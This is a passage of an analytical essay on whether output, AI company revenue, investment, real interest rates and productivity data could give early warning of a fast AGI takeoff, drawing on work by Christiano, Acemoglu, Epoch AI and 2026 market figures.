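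Besiroglu expected automation to become much faster. Engineers had to design each earlier machine for a particular job, whereas more computing power improves AI at many tasks at once, and investors can buy it. He argued that bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth only if AI remained unable to do roughly a quarter of all tasks. He also thought hard tasks would delay explosive growth rather than stop it, since automating the last of them would suddenly release the productivity gains they had held back.

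Clancy replied that there would be "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow and clinical trials take time to run. Some jobs produce no data an AI could learn from, many professions require licences, and audiences want human performers. Lawyers and advertisers on opposing sides may cancel out each other's extra effort. Whatever AI improves most could also become too cheap to count for much in total output, like Wentworth's transistors.

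Besiroglu and Ege Erdil considered many of these objections in a longer review the same year. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think high confidence was justified.

The debate mostly concerns a world that already has something like AGI, so it bears less on the economic warning argument than it may seem to. Besiroglu could be right about explosive growth and Yudkowsky right about the years before it. The sudden spurt Besiroglu expects would give little warning, since it comes when AI masters the last tasks. Clancy's bottlenecks would probably limit growth most before then, while AI still needs people to get around them.

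### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated the effect of AI of roughly the 2023 kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated the gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it. The formula is

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over or assists × average cost saving on those tasks.

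An earlier study suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, by value. Acemoglu used research on computer vision to estimate that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writing and customer service suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up somewhat over half of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 15%. The gain is therefore 4.6% × 15%, or about 0.7% over the decade, which matches the figure Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* gives for his estimate. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, far too small to see in the statistics. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn.

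Acemoglu's formula is a good approximation for small changes, but it can't describe an economy near AGI. Most of the gap between its estimate and the explosive forecasts comes from the inputs. If AI did the same 4.6% of tasks free and without limit, the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5 would give a gain of about 5% if the freed workers stayed idle and 10% if they moved to other tasks. If AI took on all 20% of the affected tasks and halved their cost, Acemoglu's formula would give 10% over the decade, or about a percentage point a year, which economists would certainly notice.

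His estimate therefore helps explain why output might look normal while firms adopt systems like those of 2023. It can't show that output would still look normal when much better systems exist, because all its inputs are based on the weaker systems.

### Sectors that resist

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado reached a similarly low expectation by going through the economy one industry at a time. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Dourado thought AI might turn out the same way, because the biggest industries have problems that better software doesn't solve. Planning rules largely determine the cost of housing in big cities. Energy projects wait years for permits and lawsuits. The cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mainly because of dysfunction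 within the industry. He expected AI to transform the media, where no regulator stands in the way, but estimated that the whole industry made up perhaps 2% of world output.

Dourado admitted that in about 1998, after watching a video online at one frame per second, he wrongly concluded that online video would never work. But he pointed out that he would have been right to predict that it would never contribute much to economic growth.

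*Heretical thoughts on AI* applies Yudkowsky's argument about regulation to specific industries, and it has the same weakness. A commenter on the forum copy argued that growth in semiconductors alone could speed up the world economy while every industry on Dourado's list stagnated. If semiconductors grew 30% a year, they would become the main cause of faster growth by around 2040, and if they grew 100% a year, by around 2030.

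### GATE's planner

Davidson had to assume how spending on AI would grow. In March 2025 Epoch AI, the group Besiroglu had helped to lead, published *GATE*, a model in which spending responds to what AI is worth. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. With more effective compute, AI can do more tasks, and more copies of it, called digital workers, can work on each one. Output rises, and some of it is reinvested in AI.

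An imaginary planner divides the world's output at each moment between consumption, chips, chip research, software research, and ordinary machines and buildings, so as to give people the best consumption over time. Tasks have an elasticity of substitution below one, so the tasks AI can't do limit how much the others add to output. By default, workers move immediately to the tasks AI can't do, as in the fourfold and 25-fold cases above, but users can instead assume that nobody ever changes task. Building quickly costs more than building slowly.

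According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical podcast review, reported that the world economy grows 23% in 2027 in the model's default run. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, the model's planner puts over a fifth of yearly output into AI even when it is uncertain whether full automation is possible.

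Windfall Trust puts the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies in 2025 at about $380 billion, roughly 1/65 of what the model's planner would invest. Epoch AI took the gap as a sign that the world might be investing far too little, but it is at least as likely that the model is too optimistic. The planner knows how automation will unfold, faces no regulators or competitors, and collects all the benefits of research, which private firms share with everyone else. Epoch AI accepted that the model still needed calibrating to real data. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it lets AI speed up research on chips and software but not on anything else.

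The planner has to pay for chips before they can do any work, so investment rises before output. That order supports the warning argument, but real investors would invest early only if they shared some of the planner's confidence. The optional version with uncertainty shows why they might not. In it, the planner considers several paths that look identical at first, all but one of which stall before full automation. Until the paths separate, the planner can't tell from the figures on automation whether AGI is coming, and economists watching real figures would have the same problem.

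### Forecasts in 2026

A newer model uses companies' spending to estimate the boom that would justify it. Windfall Trust says its researchers estimated that the five companies' spending would reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19% of private fixed investment in the United States. In the model, a boom makes each data centre more valuable, so firms build more until the return falls back to its normal level. How much they invest therefore depends on the size of the boom they expect. An economist can infer that expectation from their spending, but not whether the boom will happen.

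Economists did not converge as the evidence accumulated. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collected forecasts of what AI would add to yearly growth over ten years, which ranged from 0.1% to 30%. Some are for the United States and others for the world, and some are for productivity rather than output. More importantly, the forecasters assumed different AI capabilities. Acemoglu considered what firms would gain from AI that helps with a few per cent of tasks, while Epoch AI considered what would happen on the way to AI that does all of them, so both could be right.

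### When the growth would show

Whether growth speeds up before AGI depends mostly on whether takeoff lasts longer than the delay before firms adopt the AI. Davidson starts takeoff when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, which are worth about a tenth of world output. If firms adopted that much AI over three years, world growth would roughly double, from 3% to 6% a year. If this boom started five years after the AI became available, people would begin to see it five years before AGI in a ten-year takeoff, but two years after AGI in Davidson's median takeoff of three years.

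Growth comes well before AGI if the gap in effective compute is wide, if firms can quickly fit partial automation into existing jobs, and if workers move easily to the tasks that remain. It also helps if some large industry, such as chips, can expand freely. Growth comes at the end if the gap is narrow, if firms must reorganise before they benefit, or if most of the value of automating the other tasks depends on automating the last ones.

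Bottlenecks in the wider economy delay the boom, while bottlenecks in AI research slow the takeoff and leave more time for growth to become visible. Output is therefore least useful as a warning when bottlenecks are tight in the economy and loose in research, the combination implied by Davidson's rough guesses of sixfold and a hundredfold.

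## 2023 to 2026: AI revenue, investment and interest rates as early signs

In 2023 Christiano wrote that, on either view of takeoff, AI has a large effect on total output only fairly close to the end. For earlier evidence, he proposed looking at how much AI systems earn in the years before they can double world output within a single year.

### Revenue on a logarithmic scale

On the slow-takeoff view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes, so their revenue must pass through every smaller figure first. People who expect a fast takeoff think revenue will be smaller at that point, but they rarely say how much smaller. Christiano supposed that they would put it somewhere between $10 million, which a handful of people in a basement might earn, and $10 trillion, just short of the slow view. He spread the probability evenly across the six factors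 of ten in that range.

Each tenfold rise in revenue without a takeoff then removes a sixth of the fast view's original probability. Revenue reaching $1 billion without a takeoff has a probability of about 1 under the slow view and 4/6 under the fast view, so the odds should move towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1 ÷ (4/6), or 3/2. At $100 billion, only 2/6 is left and the factor is 3, so somebody who started at even odds would give slow takeoff a probability of 75%.

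The number of factors of ten depends on the ceiling chosen for AI's annual revenue. By Christiano's own test, a takeoff could still be fast after AI earned $10 trillion a year, so he was willing to raise the ceiling to $100 trillion, which gives seven factors of ten.

| Yearly AI revenue reached without a takeoff | Shift towards slow takeoff, $10 trillion ceiling | Shift towards slow takeoff, $100 trillion ceiling |
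|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 |
| $10 trillion | rules out fast takeoff | 7 |

Rising revenue can only count against a fast takeoff here. Christiano thought this was how the two views differ. If Alice expects the world to end on a fixed date and Bob expects it to end at a random moment before then, Bob's view becomes less likely every day that nothing happens.

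He also warned that revenue depends on accounting, since it includes work that one firm sells to another but not the same work done in-house. He thought the cost of running AI might be a more reliable measure, especially if large technology companies use most of what their AI produces.

### Whether language models are on the path to AGI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to work more like a brain than language models do, rejected the calculation. In his view, nobody had yet built a forerunner of AGI, and language models were a different sort of software whose earnings had no bearing on how abruptly AGI would arrive. The law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, he pointed out, so it would be odd to assume the law gives every possible half-life equal probability and then lose confidence in it when physicists measure the real one.

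Byrnes also thought $1 billion had never been in doubt. The translation industry alone was reportedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. He saw no reason to give Christiano credit for that prediction, because the controversial one was about $100 trillion. He thought language models might matter about as much as the internet and then level off.

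Christiano replied that anybody who expects a fast takeoff is also predicting that systems short of AGI won't transform the world first, and so must think those systems' revenue will stop growing at some point. If Byrnes put all his doubt on the step from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, he would update only at that step, but Christiano asked on what principle revenue could reach $1 trillion and not $10 trillion. The most realistic way he could see to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems was to believe that AGI would arrive too soon for them to grow large.

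Byrnes is right that the even spread was Christiano's invention, and the factor of 3 depends on it. The calculation also leaves out Byrnes's possibility that AI becomes an ordinary, very valuable technology and no takeoff comes for decades. On that view, $100 billion is as likely as it is on Christiano's. Revenue begins to distinguish the two views only when it far exceeds what earlier technologies brought in. Christiano nonetheless treated the revenue and investment of the time as evidence on that question too, and raised from 25% to 50% his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to a transformation.

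### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

In 2023 Christiano guessed that large general AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year and perhaps $10 billion two or three years later. Revenue has grown much faster than that. Most published figures are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year, typically by multiplying the latest month by twelve (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus for a share listing in October 2026, and the prospectus gives better figures for its revenue. Revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, which leaves about $16.7 billion for the third quarter, an annual pace of about $67 billion. The Next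 Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026) put the annual pace at $4 billion in July 2025, so it rose about 17-fold in little more than a year.

Anthropic announced in May that its run rate had passed $47 billion. The filing shows that it booked $11.56 billion for the second quarter, or about $46 billion a year, so the run rate was a fair description of its revenue, at least in that quarter.

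OpenAI's figures are much less reliable. Its finance chief said that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, of over $40 billion in August. That figure may not be calculated in the same way as Anthropic's. In late September, Mills (2026) reported nearly $70 billion in *Scoop*, again from unnamed sources. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), the figure was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November.

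| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion (finance chief) | about $9 billion (company) |
| Spring 2026 | no figure | $30 billion in April, $47 billion in May (company) |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion (unnamed sources) | no figure |
| Around September 2026 | nearly $70 billion (unnamed sources) or about $50 billion (later press report) | about $67 billion (from the prospectus) |
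| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion (press report) | no figure |

The two September figures for OpenAI differ by $20 billion, possibly because one includes contracts that the other leaves out. The lower one is safer to use until OpenAI publishes accounts. At that figure, the two companies' combined revenue is about $117 billion a year, or 0.1% of world output, which Mint puts at $118 trillion for 2025.

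This total leaves out Google, Microsoft and every other seller of AI, but it includes some money that AI developers pay one another. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including rival labs that trained their own models on its answers. Even so, revenue has clearly reached the $100 billion line in Christiano's calculation, which gives a shift of about 3 with his original ceiling and 2.4 with the higher one. Revenue is also nearly twice that of the translation industry, so Byrnes's example no longer covers it. It is still only about a tenth of the trillion-dollar computing industry he used for scale.

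The level of revenue is evidence for a slow takeoff, but its current growth would produce a fast one if it lasted. The two companies' combined run rate was about $29 billion at the end of 2025, so it roughly quadrupled in nine months. In Christiano's simple model of AI and human output, the takeoff fails his four-year test if AI output keeps growing more than about threefold a year.

If AI revenue quadrupled every year from 0.1% of world output, it would reach 0.4% after one year, 1.6% after two, 6.4% after three and about 26% after four. It would add roughly one percentage point to world growth in the second year and five in the third. People watching output would therefore have perhaps two years between a faint signal and an overwhelming one, which is less notice than people watching revenue have already had. But a few quarters of growth are a poor basis for a four-year forecast, as OpenAI's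 flat revenue in the autumn shows.

### Christiano's 2021 signs, five years on

In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano named several developments he expected before artificial general intelligence arrived. By late 2026, some were well under way.

| Christiano's sign | Late 2026 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Google spends hundreds of billions on automating AI research | The five largest cloud companies may spend $755 billion on capital in 2026, for all purposes | Partly met |
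| Chip-making expands and bids up the price of inputs | Memory has become much dearer, and AI chips sell far above cost | Mostly met |
| Investors finance trillions in AI and chip research | Capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, mostly on data centres | Partly met |
| AI revenue is in the trillions | About $0.12 trillion for the two leading developers | Unmet |
| Google and its peers are 10 to 20% of the US economy | About 5% for the four largest, by a generous measure | Unmet |
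| World output grows 10% in a year | Ordinary growth | Unmet |

Windfall Trust estimates that the five companies' capital spending was about 1.2% of US output in 2025 and would be about 2.4% in 2026, although some of the money goes to data centres abroad. Doubling in a year would be fast, but it would be well short of the tenfold jump in research spending that would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view.

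Yudkowsky's threshold of $50 billion for a single AGI project must be close too. Anthropic alone has committed to $900.9 billion in long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. However, much of that computing will serve customers, and the company hasn't spent most of the money yet.

Chip prices are harder to interpret, because high prices partly reflect demand for AI and partly a lack of rivals. In 2021 Christiano thought Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was charging about ten times its costs, and he expected competition from firms such as Google to erode that margin. He predicted that Nvidia's shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead it became the most valuable company in the world, and in recent years it has kept around 70 to 75 cents of each dollar of sales after direct production costs. Memory prices are easier to interpret. From late 2025 manufacturers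 moved capacity towards the memory that AI chips need, and makers of ordinary phones and laptops had to pay much more for theirs, which is close to what Christiano described.

Revenue is the least complete part of his picture. He also said in 2021 that AI could fairly easily reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by attracting money that firms already spent on technology research. Today's total is still within that range, so companies could be paying for AI out of existing budgets without changing much about how they work.

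Growth to that total was also steeper than he expected. His 2021 guess for the code-writing model Codex implied at most about $320 million a year by 2026. Coding is now one of the main reasons businesses buy AI from either company, and it brings in far more than that. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a jump in income anywhere, he would choose a lightly regulated field such as coding, but he made no forecast, so he deserves only a little credit for it.

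The revenue of Google and its peers has barely risen relative to US output. Alphabet, Google's parent, had worldwide revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, equal to about 1.3% of US output. The combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta was equal to about 5%, up from a little over 4% in 2021. These figures overstate the firms' shares of output because revenue includes the value of what they bought from other firms.

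### Whether the investment is a bubble

Most of the signs seen so far concern spending, and investors can spend heavily on something that later disappoints them. Anthropic's spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. About half is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $67 billion at that pace. Some of its suppliers are also shareholders. A supplier that invests in an AI developer and then sells it computing gets part of its own money back as sales, which makes demand look stronger than it is.

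If data centres and chips last five years on average, the five cloud companies would need to earn about $150 billion a year just to recover their 2026 spending, before running costs or profit. OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its growth "may not be sustainable".

On the other side, the customers are real. Between September 2025 and September 2026 the number paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Kahawatungu reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, the first in the six quarters that the filing covers. The company's enormous loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year consists mostly of a $72.4 billion accounting charge, which arose because its convertible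 notes and similar instruments became more valuable. Investors can talk each other into a high share price, but somebody buying software has less reason to join in. (Some of these buyers may still be experimenting.)

Investment may well be too high for the revenue of the next few years, even if that revenue is genuine. But a crash wouldn't show that AGI was far away, which is a bigger problem for the argument that the economy would give warning. Internet use kept growing after technology shares collapsed in 2000. If AI investment fell by half in 2027 while the systems kept improving, anyone relying on investment as a sign would relax at the wrong time.

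High investment doesn't prove that AGI is near, either. Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and calls the estimate probably too low. If the total starts in 2026, it averages less than $4 trillion a year, or about 3% of world output. An impact of that size would justify building many data centres even without a takeoff.

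### Real interest rates

Revenue and investment concern what firms are doing now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed in early 2023 to look instead at what investors expect over the next few decades, using the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Their starting point is a standard formula in economics:

*r* = ρ + σ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. ρ measures impatience, including the risk of dying before spending one's savings. σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Someone who expects to be much richer later has little reason to save and would rather borrow, so lenders can charge higher interest.

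If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. If they are certain of 30% growth, it is 1% + 1 × 30% = 31%. If people believe there is a 10% yearly risk that everybody dies, ρ rises from 1% to about 11%, and with 2% growth the real rate is about 13%.

Interest rates have an important advantage over output as an early sign because they can rise before growth does. Investors who expected a sudden takeoff before their bonds matured would push rates up even if growth stayed at 3% until AGI arrived. In principle, then, interest rates could give a warning in the kind of future that Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky described.

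Kokotajlo suggested tracking the market value of the leading AI projects, but Chow and colleagues think share prices are a worse guide than interest rates. Expected disaster lowers share prices and expected abundance may raise them, so the two effects can cancel out. Expected abundance may instead lower them, because it raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today.

Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates were far too low for investors to be expecting AGI soon. At the end of 2022, real yields on both 10-year and 30-year US government bonds were 1.6%, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. In a later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they found support for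 the link between growth and rates in surveys of growth forecasts and in unexpected changes in the value of patents.

The 31% figure can mislead because nobody is certain of a boom. To estimate the effect of a possible boom, suppose there is a probability *p* that money will become worthless to a bondholder before the bond matures, because the holder is either dead or extremely rich. The bond then loses a share *p* of its value, so if it matures in *T* years, its annual yield has to rise by about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

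| Chance of such a change before the bond matures | Rise in the 10-year yield | Rise in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors thought AGI of this kind had a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, 10-year real yields would be about seven percentage points above normal, but they have not risen nearly that much. A 10% chance would be much harder to detect, especially in the 30-year yield, which moves by 0.4 points for many reasons.

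### Real yields since 2022

Real yields have risen a good deal since Chow and colleagues wrote. The 30-year real yield was 2.91% in July 2026, up from −0.6% at the end of 2021 (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). On 23 November it was 3.19%, and the 10-year real yield was 2.78%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). An auction of 10-year inflation-protected bonds that month produced the highest yield since July 2002.

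Since the end of 2022, the 10-year yield has risen by about 1.2 percentage points and the 30-year yield by about 1.6. If AI explained the entire rise, the formula above would give a roughly 11% chance of a transformation within ten years and 38% within thirty. Those probabilities are plausible, and many forecasters would give higher ones.

But the rise in yields also has more ordinary explanations. Richter points out that the Federal Reserve had pushed real yields below zero by buying a large part of the market for these bonds, so some of the rise is a return to normal. A *US-Anleihen* report from a week earlier attributes the jump in November to investors expecting the Federal Reserve to raise rates further. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) attributes the selloff to the supply of debt. The US government owes $40 trillion and issues over $230 billion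 of long-term bonds every quarter, and lenders want extra yield for holding them.

In Mint's account, AI affects interest rates through corporate borrowing. Companies issued nearly $1.7 trillion of debt in the first eight months of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, partly to pay for AI. This borrowing raises interest rates because firms are competing for savings, regardless of what people expect about growth in 2040. Part of the rise in yields may therefore come from the investment boom, and counting that part as separate evidence would be a mistake.

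### Do investors' expectations move yields the way the theory requires?

A cleaner test is to look at bond yields on the days when investors learn something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) did this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* for 30 major model releases by four developers between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that crowd forecasters saw as good news about the pace of AI progress.

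This suggests that investors take AI seriously, but it is the opposite of what the formula predicts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the result a puzzle. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, note that the conventional reading is that investors lowered their growth forecasts when a better model came out, but doubt that this fully explains the result. Another possible explanation is that people fear a disaster they expect to survive. Chow and colleagues observed that this fear makes people save more, which lowers rates. For example, a worker who thinks a new model may take her job has a good reason to save. If AI news can push yields either way, a modest yield is much weaker evidence that investors expect no major change from AI.

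Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The formula linking growth to interest rates works if growth means more of the same goods, since an extra dollar matters less to somebody who already has plenty. It may fail if AI brings goods that nobody can buy today. A person who expects a treatment that adds forty years to her life might save hard to afford it. *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, an exchange on the same point, includes a sensible reply. One participant still guessed that an extra dollar would be worth less after a boom, and thought that low rates remained some evidence that investors don't expect AGI soon, though nobody can read their beliefs directly from the rate.

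Inequality could also weaken the signal. If only a few people in Silicon Valley expect to become rich, everyone else may keep saving as before. Chow and colleagues answered that market prices reflect wealthy investors more than poor ones, and that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting most people. The first argument is stronger because it holds even if only a few people benefit.

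The remaining possibility is that investors are wrong. Chow and colleagues estimated that if so, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. Normally, better-informed investors would take that opportunity, and their trades would correct the price. But a bet on AGI pays off when the winner is either dead or too rich to need the money, so somebody who was sure that AGI was five years away might sensibly spend more now and leave the bond market alone. An investor could profit earlier if others changed their minds and yields rose before AGI arrived, but this means betting on when they will notice. If they notice only a few months beforehand, yields would stay low until then and give no earlier warning.

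## 2023 to 2026: what output, productivity and jobs have shown

Bond yields reflect investors' expectations about the future, while output, productivity and employment measure what has already happened. If the economic warning argument is right, these measures should change before AGI arrives. The United States is the best place to look because it is home to most of the leading developers and many of their customers.

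### Output and productivity since 2024

US output grew by about 2.8% in 2024 and a little over 2% in 2025, but quarterly growth varied widely. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts annual rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. In 2026 the rate was 2.1% in the first quarter and 2.2% in the second. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put the third-quarter rate at 4.3% in its official release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth over the latest four quarters was about 2.2%, roughly the pace of the 2010s.

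The third quarter's 4.3% growth may not last, since growth was 4% in spring 2025 and had almost stopped by that winter. The figure is also uncertain, as the Bureau's first estimate was 3.4%. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the upward revision in investment mainly to new data on software prices. Statisticians estimate how much software firms bought by dividing spending by a price index, so lowering the index raises measured output. Such a correction can be larger than any effect economists currently attribute to AI.

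Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better place to look for an effect of using AI. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), because businesses produced 3.7% more with 0.1% more hours. That estimate predates the Bureau's upward revision of output, so the next one will probably be higher. Over the whole year the gain was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Annual average growth was 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to figures CME Group listed in March 2026.

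Productivity has grown 2.2% a year in this business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the last one, from 2007 to 2019. Over nearly seven years, the difference adds up to about 5% more output per hour. However, the cycle was almost three years old when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and productivity growth has not picked up since 2024. The latest yearly gain is close to the average since 1947.

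Workers' share of business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This share should fall if machines were taking over tasks from people, but it has been falling, with interruptions, since about 2000, so the new low is weak evidence about AI.

### How much of the growth is construction

AI could account for a large share of growth even when growth is ordinary, and much of the public argument has been about how large that share is. Economists have mostly measured the effect of building data centres, because that is what the national accounts record. According to Gizmodo (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information-processing equipment and software, while Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, called the contribution of AI investment that year "basically zero".

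Most of the gap comes from imports. If a company spends $100 on a server that contains $80 of foreign parts, the accounts add $100 to investment and subtract $80 for imports, so US output rises by $20. Furman's figure does not subtract imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the results. In the last quarter of 2025, the spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 of the 2.1 points of growth.

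Private-sector estimates are similar or lower. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, estimated that AI contributed 0.3 points of the 2.5 percent US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and later put the direct boost at about 0.2 points. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis for the bank ING, shows how much these estimates depend on definitions.

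| What counts as AI investment | Share of US growth, year to the second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment, software and data centres | 50% |
| Computers and software only | 44% |
| The narrower group, less net imports | 36% |

Knightley settles on about a third. With growth near 2%, that is roughly 0.7 points.

AI's share of growth can mislead, because it depends on how the rest of the economy is doing. According to Federal Reserve staff figures, AI contributed five times as much to growth in early 2026 as in late 2025, but its share of growth fell from about 70% in late 2025, when the economy barely grew, to about 35%.

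These sums also don't show what would have happened without the boom. Investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters, and Knightley thinks technology spending crowded it out. If so, the boom's true contribution is smaller than the accounts show. But rising share prices have also made wealthy households spend more, an effect Knightley roughly estimates at 0.44% of output. This effect depends on what investors expect AI to earn, so it would disappear if they lost their optimism, whatever AI could do.

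Subtracting imports is slightly misleading for the warning argument, because Christiano's test concerns world output. An imported server that adds little to American output adds to that of Taiwan or South Korea, and Taiwan's economy grew by more than 7% in 2025. The gross figure is therefore more accurate for the world. Even so, the spending shows only that firms are building machines, which raises output during construction whether or not the machines prove useful.

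### Adoption and profits

The evidence on AI use is less clear, partly because it depends on who is asked and how. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. Around the same time, only about one firm in ten told the US Census Bureau that it used AI. The Bureau had been asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, so a manager whose staff used it only to write emails might reasonably have said no. In late 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share of firms reporting AI use nearly doubled.

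That jump came from the change in the question's wording. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that, on the new question alone, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. This growth is steady, but AI companies' revenue grew fourfold over a similar period. Both can be true if existing customers are spending far more, as Anthropic's accounts show. The survey also counts a firm that tried a chatbot once that fortnight the same as one that runs its whole support desk on AI. Soto and colleagues note that use remains shallow even where many firms report it.

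Large firms are further along in adopting AI. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

This is less damning than it looks. The question covered only whether there was an effect, not its size, so the 37% could all be gaining more than last year. Profit is also a poor measure of productivity in a competitive market. If every insurer halves the cost of handling a claim, premiums fall and customers get most of the benefit. Still, if the technology were about to transform the economy, more firms would presumably have reported gains in a year when so many expanded its use.

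### From written code to shipped software

AI has gone furthest in software, so software best shows how gains at one task spread through the rest of a business. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. It then began a larger experiment with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI probably stayed away, so METR concluded that the results were unreliable and likely to understate the gains.

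Researchers have since studied records of ordinary work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. Productivity was measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check. The company paid for AI tools without limits, and He and colleagues regard it as close to a best case.

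One study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests each developer submitted per month rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output changed little at the target date, but it rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

The 2.09 figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He et al.'s preferred estimate, a 1.46-fold increase, compares each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months whose use of AI did not change. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% gain could be due to chance. He et al. argue that these methods wrongly attribute gains that grow with AI use to general changes over time. They may be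 right, but without random assignment the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The extra work seems to be real. Pull requests became larger, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. The trouble came in review, where each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss slower damage such as code that is hard to maintain.

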